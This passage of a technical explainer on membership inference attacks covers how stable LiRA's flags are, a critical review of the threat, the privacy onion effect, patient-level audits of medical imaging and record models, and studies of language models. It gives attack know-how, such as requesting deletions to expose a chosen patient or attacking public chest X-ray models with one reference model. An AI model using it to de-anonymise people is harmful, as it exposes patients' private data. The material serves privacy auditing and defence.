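At an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%, the source of the threshold hardly mattered for the standard models. When 1% of the tested examples were members, precision was 51% either way. With stronger measures, precision was 22%, the same as an exact false-positive rate of 0.1% would give. The low precision at this rate comes mainly from the small share of members and the lower true-positive rate, rather than from the difficulty of setting a threshold. A tester who wants to describe an outside attacker should take the threshold from shadow models and report the false-positive rate it actually produces.

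### Whether repeated runs flag the same examples

LiRA's lists of flagged pictures were unstable across the 12 repeated CIFAR-10 runs. Typically, about half of the pictures flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. The pictures flagged in all 12 runs made up 7.6% of those flagged in any run at a 0.001% false-positive rate, and 15.2% at 0.1%. Across runs with four different training configurations, the share was 2.5%.

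The list still changed from run to run under stricter rules. Jebreel and Sánchez kept only pictures that the attack did not wrongly flag in any of a run's 128 OUT models. When they also required a correct flag in at least one of the 128 IN models, 90 pictures met the rule in all 12 runs and 4,817 met it in at least one. When they required 64 correct flags, no pictures met the rule in all 12 runs and 401 met it in at least one.

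Part of this decline would occur even if each picture's exposure stayed the same. If a picture has a 50% chance of making the list in each of 12 independent runs, it will almost certainly appear at least once, but it has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of appearing every time. The rankings support this reading, since most pictures that dropped out of the top 1% did not fall far. About 70% of them were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%.

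It is a mistake to treat one run's list of vulnerable examples as complete, as becomes clear when the list changes with the seed. Exposure rankings help because they are more stable, especially if the tester takes a larger group from the top or combines several runs. Jebreel and Sánchez also point out that the instability does not make any particular released model safe. The attack may still identify a person in that model, even if it would not have done so after another training run.

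### The case that these tests overstate the threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They reviewed 13 prominent attacks on classifiers, which their inventors had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for a realistic attack:

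| Condition | How the review judged it | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not overfitted | Training accuracy at most 10 percentage points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The target is good enough to deploy | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| Flags are reliable | Precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members, with almost no false positives | 16 of 61 |
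| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model and no very expensive guessing method | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The review concludes that developers who add noise for differential privacy may be giving up accuracy unnecessarily, and that regulators might relax their requirements for models that only make predictions.

It also presents a "membership paradox", which would apply however good the attacks became. Suppose an attacker wants to learn a confidential fact about someone by showing that the person's record was in the training set. If the training set covers only part of the population, the record might belong to someone else with similar known details, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If the training set covers everyone, the attacker learns nothing from membership.

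The paradox applies least in the cases where membership is most sensitive. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, membership reveals the diagnosis even if the training set does not include every cancer patient. Deniability depends on how many other people could match the attacker's information. If the attacker has the person's actual scan or a full set of blood results, there may be no one else who matches. The review acknowledges that membership can itself be sensitive, but its paradox is mostly about learning some further fact.

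Some of the conditions are also stricter than they seem. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a model needs about 94.5% to count as good enough to deploy. The better-regularised models that Jebreel and Sánchez proposed as realistic have 94.1% accuracy and would fail this condition. The condition on computation excludes LiRA because it needs many shadow models, but Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10 in only about 29 hours. Training many shadow models is a real obstacle if the target model cost millions to train, but not if it is a small classifier. Reliability is mainly a problem for the older attacks. LiRA met the reliability condition on four of its five datasets and RMIA met it on all five, although both results came from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, which the review then adjusted to 10% members.

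### Why an audit uses a strong attack

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing a model from forecasting what attackers will do. In audit mode, the tester knows which examples are members and uses this to choose the attack's best settings, so that the test measures the worst leakage the method can reveal. In attack mode, the tester must choose the settings using shadow models and other data. Setting a threshold on the target's own data is therefore an error in attack mode, although it is legitimate in an audit.

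Auditors have good reason to assume a stronger attacker, because a weak attack makes leakage look smaller than it is and they can't detect the mistake from the result. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences without formal guarantees and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. Some of those evaluations had used outdated attacks or had not adapted them to the defence. For example, the HAMP defence replaces the model's confidences with random ones but keeps the classes in the same order. This hides the signal from an attack that uses confidences, but not from one that uses only the predicted label.

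The same experiments weaken the review's argument about how much accuracy is lost with differential privacy. None of the five earlier evaluations had compared its defence with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88%, with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. At similar accuracy, it still protected the most exposed examples better than any of the five defences.

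Average precision can also fall below the 95% that the review requires for reliability when precision for an individual example exceeds it. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, Aerni and colleagues found a true-positive rate of about 4% for CIFAR-10 as a whole and 99.9% for the most exposed picture. If 10% of candidates are members, these rates give a precision of 82% for the whole dataset and 99% for that picture. Even if the prior chance of membership is only 1%, a flag on that picture is right 91% of the time.

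Jebreel and Sánchez still recommend LiRA for auditing. Their results are a good reason not to present an audit as a prediction that outsiders' attacks will succeed, but do not show that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues suggest running the same attack in both modes. The difference between the results shows how much of the measured leakage depends on information that only the auditor has.

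## Audits of individual examples and patients

The most exposed examples in a dataset tend to be unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. When Carlini and colleagues added odd pictures to CIFAR-10, the most exposed were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels.

A network that has not trained on a particular photograph of a cat labelled "ship" gives that label a very low score, and training on the photograph raises the score sharply. The score rises less for a CIFAR-100 picture of a mushroom labelled "ship", because a network that has not trained on the picture does not strongly favour any of the ten classes.

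### One picture in 50,000

Some pictures in the original dataset are also extremely exposed. In the 20,000-model experiment by Aerni and colleagues, the most exposed picture had a true-positive rate of 99.9% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 4% for the dataset as a whole. The pictures near the top of their ranking include people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

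An average can hide leakage about one person. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a procedure that publishes only whether one particular person is in the dataset. If the dataset has 50,000 people, an attack's average true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. Doubling the dataset halves that figure, but the procedure still reveals whether that person is in it.

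The same problem can make a weak defence look strong. Aerni and colleagues attacked several defences with LiRA, first on 500 ordinary pictures and then on 500 canaries chosen to suit each defence. These are the true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

| Training method | Ordinary pictures | Canaries | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
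| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |

RelaxLoss exposes nearly eight times as many canaries as DP-SGD, although the two look equally private on ordinary pictures. The attack also detects 72% of the canaries under data-free distillation, which looks the safest of all. This method trains a first network on the private pictures, uses that network to generate synthetic ones, and trains the released network only on the synthetic pictures.

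### The privacy onion

A developer who knows which examples are exposed might delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the dataset and measured each picture's exposure by how often LiRA classified its membership correctly. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed pictures and repeated the experiment on the remaining 45,000.

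On the full dataset, LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate was 1.5%. For the 45,000 safer pictures alone it was 0.1%, so the developer would expect that rate after deleting the others. The actual rate after retraining was 0.6%, because deleting the exposed pictures had left some of the remaining ones more exposed than before.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the effect. Random error was tiny, since exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998. Deleting 5,000 random pictures left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. They also tested whether the deletion had freed room in the network to memorize other pictures, but filling that room with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures did not make the remaining CIFAR-10 pictures any safer. The effect also persisted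 after they removed 5,275 duplicates.

Part of the gap between 0.1% and 0.6% may still come from the threshold. The 0.1% figure uses a threshold set on all 50,000 pictures, and the 5,000 exposed ones probably caused many of the false positives. Without them, a lower threshold gives the same false-positive rate, so the attack can flag more members even if no remaining picture has become more exposed.

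Their results for individual pictures avoid this problem because they count correct guesses about one picture at a time. For the ten pictures whose exposure rose most, excluding those with duplicates, deleting all 5,000 pictures raised the attack's average accuracy from 71% to 90%. Deleting only 25 pictures chosen for each of the ten raised it to about 82%. To choose the 25, Carlini and colleagues used the models they had already trained to find pictures whose absence made the attack on the target more accurate.

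This happens because similar pictures make each other's membership harder to detect. Suppose a dataset contains two photographs of boats on land, one stranger than the other. A network that trains on the stranger one also learns to label the other fairly well, so the other photograph's OUT scores are high and its membership is hard to detect. Once the developer deletes the stranger photograph, those OUT scores fall and the remaining photograph's membership becomes easier to detect.

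The effect is strongest among pictures just below the most exposed layer. For ten random pictures, deleting the 25 most influential others raised the attack's accuracy only from 67% to 71%. For ten pictures that had been almost completely safe, accuracy rose from 51% to 57%, and to 61% for some of them. Deleting the exposed pictures 100 at a time over 50 rounds, with a new audit after each, worked no better than deleting all 5,000 at once.

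### Exposure is not a fixed property of an example

An exposure score therefore describes an example within a particular dataset. If a company deletes 50 people's records and retrains its model, someone who was safe in last year's audit may no longer be. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause this deliberately by requesting the deletion of records that hide a chosen target. A company that retrains after deletions needs to repeat the audit, and a low score does not justify refusing a deletion request.

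Leakage depends on the training method as well as the data. Aerni and colleagues tested MoCo, a self-supervised method that first learns from pictures without their labels, so a wrong label cannot make a picture stand out at that stage. When the attacker could inspect the part of the network trained at this stage, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate was 23.6% for CIFAR-10 pictures, whether or not their labels were correct, and 65.0% for unusual pictures from ImageNet.

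With SELENA, near-duplicates make an example easier to detect, the reverse of their usual effect. SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network to copy their predictions. For each picture, the final network copies only networks that did not train on that picture. But when it copies predictions for a near-duplicate, some of those networks did train on the original, and their predictions can leak information about it. The attack detected 13.8% of mislabelled canaries without a near-duplicate and 52.7% when each canary had a near-duplicate in about half of the training sets. It detected 99.7% when an exact copy was always in the training data.

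Exposure can still be very stable within one dataset and one training method, as the correlation of 0.9998 shows. It is reasonable to call some people the most exposed in a hospital's current model, but not to call anyone safe to include in every model.

### A patient-level audit of medical models

Knolle and colleagues applied the design to seven clinical datasets. For each one, they trained 200 models, each on the records of a random half of the patients:

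| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 | 1 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 1.2 |
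| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 2.1 |

Most of the models did tasks that a hospital would use them for, such as finding signs of disease in X-rays. The mammogram models estimated breast density, which affects cancer risk, and the emergency department models predicted whether a patient would be admitted. The main audit used small networks with about 1.5 million parameters. Knolle and colleagues tuned the settings once per dataset, with 50 random trials, and took several measures against overfitting. Although each model trained on only half of the patients, its diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

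The first experiments divided the data by record instead of by patient. This understated the exposure of patients with several similar records, because most OUT models for one record had trained on other records from the same patient.

Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, calculated from fitted bell curves, because recognising any one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data. Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counted as a separate patient.

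Taking the highest of several noisy estimates makes patients with many records look somewhat more exposed than they are, though luck cannot plausibly explain an AUC of 0.95. The maximum can also understate a patient's exposure, because a real attacker could combine the patient's records. Suppose ten records each have a true AUC of 0.70. If their scores vary independently and follow bell curves of equal spread, adding them gives an AUC of 0.95. Scores for similar records usually rise and fall together, so the actual gain would be smaller. A tester can measure this gain without training more models, by adding up each patient's scores within every model and calculating one AUC from the totals.

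### Near-chance averages and near-certain patients

Knolle and colleagues first ran LiRA in the usual way, averaging over ten target models per dataset and using the other 190 as shadow models. The attack did not do much better than guessing. But when they looked at results for each patient separately, using the same kind of models, they found a small group of highly exposed patients in every dataset. For some people, the attack was almost always right.

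Both results can be true because the exposed group is so small. If 20 out of 20,000 patients have an AUC of 1.0 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005. Knolle and colleagues report that measuring the true-positive rate at the usual low false-positive rates, such as 0.01%, does not solve the problem, because the true-positive rate is still an average over all records. They recommend that audits report results for each patient, or for each record if the data do not show which records belong to the same patient.

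### Larger networks and larger images

The number of highly exposed patients rose steeply when Knolle and colleagues moved from small networks to larger ones. These are the results for Fitzpatrick 17k, where vision transformers are a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small wide ResNet (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None |
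| Larger wide ResNet (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

In a dataset of this size, those shares correspond to none, one or two, about 17 and about 1,650 photographs.

Image size may also explain part of the trend that Knolle and colleagues attribute to model capacity. The biggest jump is between two networks of the same design, one of which used larger images. Larger images contain more detail by which a network can recognise a particular photograph, so the hundredfold increase cannot be attributed to network size alone. The last network had also been trained on more than 14 million everyday photographs before it was trained on images of skin conditions.

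Tuning is another possible cause. To save computation, they reused the settings they had found for the small networks, which may let larger networks overfit. Tuning each network separately would show how much of the increase remains. However, Carlini and colleagues independently found that wider CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than narrower ones of the same type.

On the skin photographs, the networks with higher exposure were also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have a reason to choose them. On CheXpert, exposure was lower overall but again rose with network size. The vision transformers there had higher exposure than the wide ResNets and were worse at diagnosis.

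Knolle and colleagues estimate that reproducing all of their experiments would take about 900 hours (38 days) on one A100, a graphics processor used for training AI models, or less than five days on eight. The experiments need this little computing time partly because most images were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, far less detail than a radiologist would use. Given the results for larger images, the main audit may understate the exposure from a full-resolution model. Training on half of the patients and drawing every subset from one pool probably make it overstate the exposure, so the percentages don't predict the exposure from any particular hospital's model.

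### Who the exposed patients are

Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs and compared its make-up with that of the whole dataset. If a group supplies 2% of all records, it should also supply about 2% of the most exposed ones. These are some of the groups that appeared more often than expected:

| Dataset | Group | Excess among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department records | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance mainly for people with low incomes | +126% |
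| Emergency department records | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency department records | Patients with a cancer diagnosis | +18% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious for cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| Mammograms | Benign findings | +60% |

An excess of 1,179% means that mammograms with suspicious findings were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset. These models were trained to estimate breast density, without labels for suspicious findings, so an image can evidently be more exposed because of an unusual feature unrelated to the model's task.

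Group size explains some of the pattern. Most of the large excesses were in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records, but across all comparisons, the correlation between small size and excess exposure was only weak to moderate. Some differences between groups may also reflect another characteristic. Knolle and colleagues warn that the differences between racial groups in the mammogram data probably reflect differences in breast density.

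The study used a chi-squared test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. This test assumes that records are independent, but one woman with an unusual feature may contribute many mammograms to the top 1%. The test can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is, especially for EMBED. Counting each patient once would be a safer check. This problem is unlikely to reverse an excess of 1,179%, but it could matter for smaller excesses.

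### Protecting patients with differential privacy

Dropping the most exposed patients would be a poor solution. The onion experiment suggests that other patients would become exposed in their place, and the hospital would lose many of its examples of suspicious mammograms. Knolle and colleagues instead retrained the electrocardiogram and mammogram models with differential privacy. Patients' exposure fell as the privacy guarantee became stronger.

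At the strongest privacy setting, an ε of 1, some patients still had AUCs above the limit that the guarantee implies. This is possible because the guarantee covered single records, and many patients had several. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 limits any attack's AUC to 0.73 for one record. For two records, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 2 and the limit rises to 0.88. Knolle and colleagues calculated tighter limits from the noise in their training method, but these also applied only to single records.

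Estimation error could also explain some of these cases, because the highest of so many AUCs are high partly by chance. Either way, a hospital that wants to protect patients should apply the guarantee to all the data a patient contributes, which Knolle and colleagues recommend but did not test.

They also expect more tuning would improve the private models' diagnoses, because they tuned them only at a very weak privacy guarantee, an ε of 100. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle notes that few hospitals or clinics use differential privacy.

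### An attack on public chest X-ray models

The audit's 200 models give the tester far more information than most attackers would have. To try a more realistic attack, Knolle and colleagues targeted two models from TorchXRayVision, a public library of chest X-ray software, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on PadChest, a third X-ray collection. They didn't train any models and needed only an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

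The test of each model used 25,000 X-rays from CheXpert and 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR. Images from the model's own training dataset counted as members and the others as non-members. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures may overstate leakage because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model usually does better on images from the hospital where it was trained, even images of patients it has never seen, so the attack could succeed partly by recognising the hospital. Knolle and colleagues say the results are not comparable with standard tests, but argue that a real attacker would face such differences too. That is true of an attacker sorting through X-rays from many hospitals. But an attacker who already knows where a patient was treated needs to tell that hospital's members from its non-members, which this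 experiment did not test. A tester could check this by holding back some of the hospital's patients from training.

### What the attacker must already have

Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the Technical University of Munich statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that an attacker needs access to the model, computers running models built on similar data, and the patient's record, perhaps from a cyberattack. The record is the hardest requirement to meet, and someone who has stolen it may already know what the patient's membership in the training data would reveal.

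An attacker does not always need a patient's full record. Knolle and colleagues repeated the attack on the emergency department models using only 20 of the 64 items in each record, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For the electrocardiogram models, they used only one of the 12 leads, which each give a separate view of the heart's electrical activity. The attack was weaker overall, but AUCs were still high for some patients. A smartwatch records roughly the equivalent of a single lead, so an attacker might not need access to a hospital's files.

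The attacker also needs the correct label, because the score is the model's confidence in that label. For a chest X-ray, this means knowing which conditions the patient had. An attacker without that information would have to guess or ask a radiologist, and the audit did not measure how much a wrong label would weaken the attack.

The harm from revealing that someone is in a dataset depends on who else is in it. Someone who learns that a person is in MIMIC-IV-ED learns only that the person visited a certain emergency department. Revealing that a person was in the training set of a model for cancer patients could do more harm. In the statement from TUM, Knolle imagines an insurer finding out years after the patient has recovered and charging a higher premium, without the patient ever learning why.

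## Applying the design to language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A tester can measure what it leaks about a passage the same way as for a picture, by training models on random parts of a pool and comparing the IN models with the OUT models. This is harder with text because the model makes hundreds of predictions for a passage instead of one, near-copies of the passage may be elsewhere in the pool, and developers often train on most of their text only once. The largest models also cost far too much to train 200 times.

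### Scoring a passage and paying for the models

The usual score for a passage is its average loss per token. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the correct next token at three positions, the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, and the average is 0.80. Another option is per-token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's top guess is correct. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but like the memorization score for labels, it misses changes in probability that don't change the top guess.

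A common rule for pretraining, called Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per model parameter (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). The computation for one run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Under this rule, a model with 100 times as many parameters also trains on 100 times as much text, so each run takes about 10,000 times as much computation. To train each model on a random half of a pool of text, the tester also needs a pool twice as large as each training set. A developer who has already trained on all the suitable text may not have a pool that large.

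### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman and Zhang's memorization score to text. For a passage x in a pool, they define:

counterfactual memorization of x = (expected accuracy on x after training with x) − (expected accuracy on x after training without x)

Both expectations average over random subsets of the pool and the randomness of training. If IN models predict 70% of a passage's tokens correctly and OUT models predict 40%, the score is 0.30. A well-known phrase scores near 0 even if models can recite it, because OUT models learn it from other documents.

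Researchers took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on random quarters of the documents, so each document had about 100 models trained with it (IN) and 300 without it (OUT). If IN and OUT scores vary equally, 300 models trained on random halves would give the same precision, but the 400 models take a third less computation because each trains on half as much text. Smaller subsets are therefore a good way to save computation, although the resulting models differ more from one trained on the whole pool.

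Rankings of the documents from two separate sets of models already agreed closely with 96 models per set. These examples from RealNews show what kinds of text scored high and low:

| Text | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| Announcement written entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Mixed English and Arabic text | 0.58 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| News report about a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
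| Template-based notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

Texts in unusual formats scored highest, followed by reports of specific events. Among websites, the United Nations Digital Library scored high, probably because many of its documents are multilingual. A site of zip-code pages built from one template scored very low. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the IN models could not learn them.

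The scores are much higher than ordinary pretraining would produce, because Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs. Accuracy on new text began to fall after about five epochs. By the end of training, the models' token prediction accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on their training documents than on new ones in all three collections. So the experiment is better evidence about which texts models memorize than about how much a typical language model memorizes.

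### Copies and near-copies

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization, with a correlation of −0.39. Their scores are low because many OUT models have trained on other copies, as in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. Measures based on what a model writes show the opposite pattern and tend to rise with the number of near-duplicates.

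Training on smaller subsets reduces this problem. If a document has four near-copies, only about 6% of its OUT models will have trained on none of them when subsets are random halves of the data, compared with 32% when they are random quarters. With quarters, about 95 of the 300 OUT models Zhang and colleagues had would allow a cleaner comparison.

Copies also make it unclear which texts count as non-members. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one article raised accuracy on another, held-out article. In one case, both articles contained the same Reuters report on archaeologists in Israel, at nearly identical web addresses. Training on the first copy raised accuracy on both copies by 0.378. A membership test that flags the second copy as a member is wrong by the exact-match definition, but it has correctly detected that the model trained on the same text.

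Some researchers therefore also count texts with a similar meaning as members. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that membership tests remain unreliable under this broader definition, because someone can poison the training data to distort the results. This matters most in a dispute where one side controls the data and has a reason to manipulate it. A tester who builds the pool can instead group the copies and include or exclude each group as a whole.

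### Members and non-members from different periods

Someone testing a released language model usually has no random split. A popular substitute is to treat documents published before the model's training cutoff date as members and later documents as non-members. But later news articles mention new people, products and events, and the style of a website or a field of research may also change. A test can separate the two groups by detecting these differences, even if the model reveals nothing about individual documents.

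Suppose the members are news articles from 2022 and the non-members are from 2024. A model trained only on 2022 articles will probably have a higher loss on stories about a 2024 election, because the candidates and issues are new to it. It may have a lower loss on a 2022 article it was not trained on than on a 2024 article. The loss then predicts publication date, and the tester mistakes this for evidence of membership.

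Earlier studies using cutoff dates reported AUCs of about 0.8, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). In controlled tests, where members and non-members come from the same distribution, such attacks often barely beat guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced the MIMIR benchmark. The paper found that several attacks without shadow models performed poorly on pretrained language models, according to *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026).

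If documents are randomly split into members and non-members, both groups have the same mix of dates, topics and styles, apart from random variation, so an attack cannot rely on those differences to tell them apart. To check an existing test set, a tester can train a classifier to separate members from non-members using only their text. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on documents it was not trained on, a successful attack on that test set does not establish leakage.

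### Random halves at up to a billion parameters

The poor results in controlled tests could mean that language models leak little or that attacks without shadow models are too weak to detect the leakage. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with designs similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they drew a pool of C4 passages and trained each model on a random half. The largest pool held about 100 million passages, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier studies of this kind.

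They attacked the models with LiRA, using a passage's loss as the score. They also tried RMIA but chose LiRA because it could reach a substantially higher AUC on pretrained models. Most experiments used 128 shadow models, so each passage had about 64 IN models and 64 OUT models.

They first tested how many shadow models were worth training, using a 140-million-parameter target trained on about 7 million passages. The counts below are for IN models, with an equal number of OUT models:

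| Increase in IN models | Relative increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 8 | 13.3% |
| From 8 to 64 | 7.6% |
| From 128 to 256 | 0.2% |

The AUC stayed below 0.7 even with 256 IN models, so having too few shadow models does not explain the attack's limited success. The AUC was 0.678 with the 64 IN and 64 OUT models used in later experiments.

Next, they varied the model's size and followed Chinchilla scaling, with one epoch of training:

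| Parameters | Training passages | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Strong attacks can therefore detect membership in pretrained language models, but not well on average. The table does not show a reliable trend with model size. In another experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass through 7 million passages, instead of 0.678. This difference is slightly larger than the one between the 604-million and 1,018-million-parameter models. Hayes and colleagues attribute it to variation between runs and substantially different learning rates.

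When every model trained on the same amount of text, about 8.3 million passages, the attack's true-positive rate at fixed false-positive rates rose steadily with model size. The effect of size was less clear under Chinchilla scaling, possibly because larger models also train on more text, which may offset the increase.

However, training on more text sometimes increased leakage. For 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million passages, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million passages and was below 0.7 at both extremes. The smallest training set filled only about 390 batches of 128 passages, so the model may not have trained long enough to learn much about any passage.

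### One epoch or several

Repeating the training data made a much larger difference. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for one epoch on its full Chinchilla-scaled dataset and another for two epochs on half of that dataset. Both processed the same number of tokens, but the AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. The second model's AUC was only 0.628 after its first epoch, so nearly all of the increase came from the second epoch.

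With 140 million parameters and 7 million passages, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. With only about 524,000 passages, it rose much faster:

| Epochs | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 |
| 13 or more | Close to 1 |

For the 44-million-parameter model, the attack's true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates was lower after the second epoch than after the first, a change the AUC does not capture. Hayes and colleagues suspect that small differences between runs strongly affect results at these rates, so a tester should run the comparison on several target models before concluding that repetition protects the most exposed passages.

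Even within one epoch, passages used near the end of training were easier to detect than those used early. Longer passages and those with rarer words also tended to be easier to detect. Removing about 14 million duplicates from C4's 365 million documents barely changed the average AUC, from 0.683 to 0.680.

### Decisions that change between training runs

An attack's average performance can be stable across training runs while its predictions about individual passages change. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 524,000 passages, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. They attacked every copy using the same 128 shadow models. The AUC averaged 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

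For each passage, they calculated the flip rate, which is the chance that the attack gives different answers for two randomly chosen copies of the model. If m of B copies lead to a guess of "member":

flip rate = 2m(B − m) / (B(B − 1))

The rate is 0 when the decision is the same for every copy and about 0.5 when the decisions split evenly. Hayes and colleagues called a passage's decisions indistinguishable from a coin flip if a standard statistical test could not rule out a 50% chance of "member". With 127 copies, a passage meets this criterion if it gets between 52 and 75 guesses of "member".

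At a 2% false-positive rate, 18.4% of members met this definition, compared with about 0.03% of non-members. About 39.8% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning that between 35 and 92 copies led to a guess of "member". At a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the attack's correct "member" guesses were for passages on which its decisions resembled a coin flip.

Data order probably explains part of this. A passage may be easy to detect in a run where it came near the end of training, but mostly forgotten in a run where it came near the start.

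Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct guess about such a passage is luck rather than reliable inference. They are right that the guess may not be repeatable, but it can provide more evidence than their conclusion suggests. Suppose the attack flags a passage in 50% of models trained on it and 2% of models not trained on it. Its decisions on the models trained on the passage look like coin flips, but a flag is 25 times as likely for those models as for the others.

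The results for non-members suggest that many of the unstable passages are of this kind. Because membership was random, these results show how often the attack would flag similar passages if the models had not trained on them. At an average false-positive rate of 2%, at most about 5% of non-members can be flagged in 52 or more of the 127 copies. Most of the 18.4% of members with coin-flip decisions would therefore have been flagged less often without training. A tester can measure the evidence for a particular passage by comparing how often the attack flags it in models trained with it (IN) and without it (OUT), but a flip rate calculated with membership fixed cannot provide that comparison.

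### Membership and verbatim extraction

Detecting that a passage was in the training data is different from getting the model to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to a 140-million-parameter model trained for one epoch and took the 1,000 passages ranked most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

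The highest probability of the model reproducing a passage was about 0.0067, or one in 150. For most passages, both members and non-members, it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower. How easily LiRA detected a passage did not correlate with how easily the model could reproduce it.

These results are compatible because membership inference depends on how much training on a passage changes its probability, while extraction requires that probability to be high. Suppose training raises the probability of each of 50 tokens from 0.10 to 0.12. The whole sequence becomes about 9,000 times as likely, which an attacker may be able to detect. But its probability is still only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the model will almost never produce it. Conversely, a model may easily reproduce a famous speech that appeared on hundreds of websites in its training data, even if one particular copy was left out.

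The experiment shows that a membership score is a poor substitute for an extraction test. However, it covers only a small model that saw each passage once, so the two kinds of leakage may be related in larger models or after repeated training.

### Scores for individual tokens

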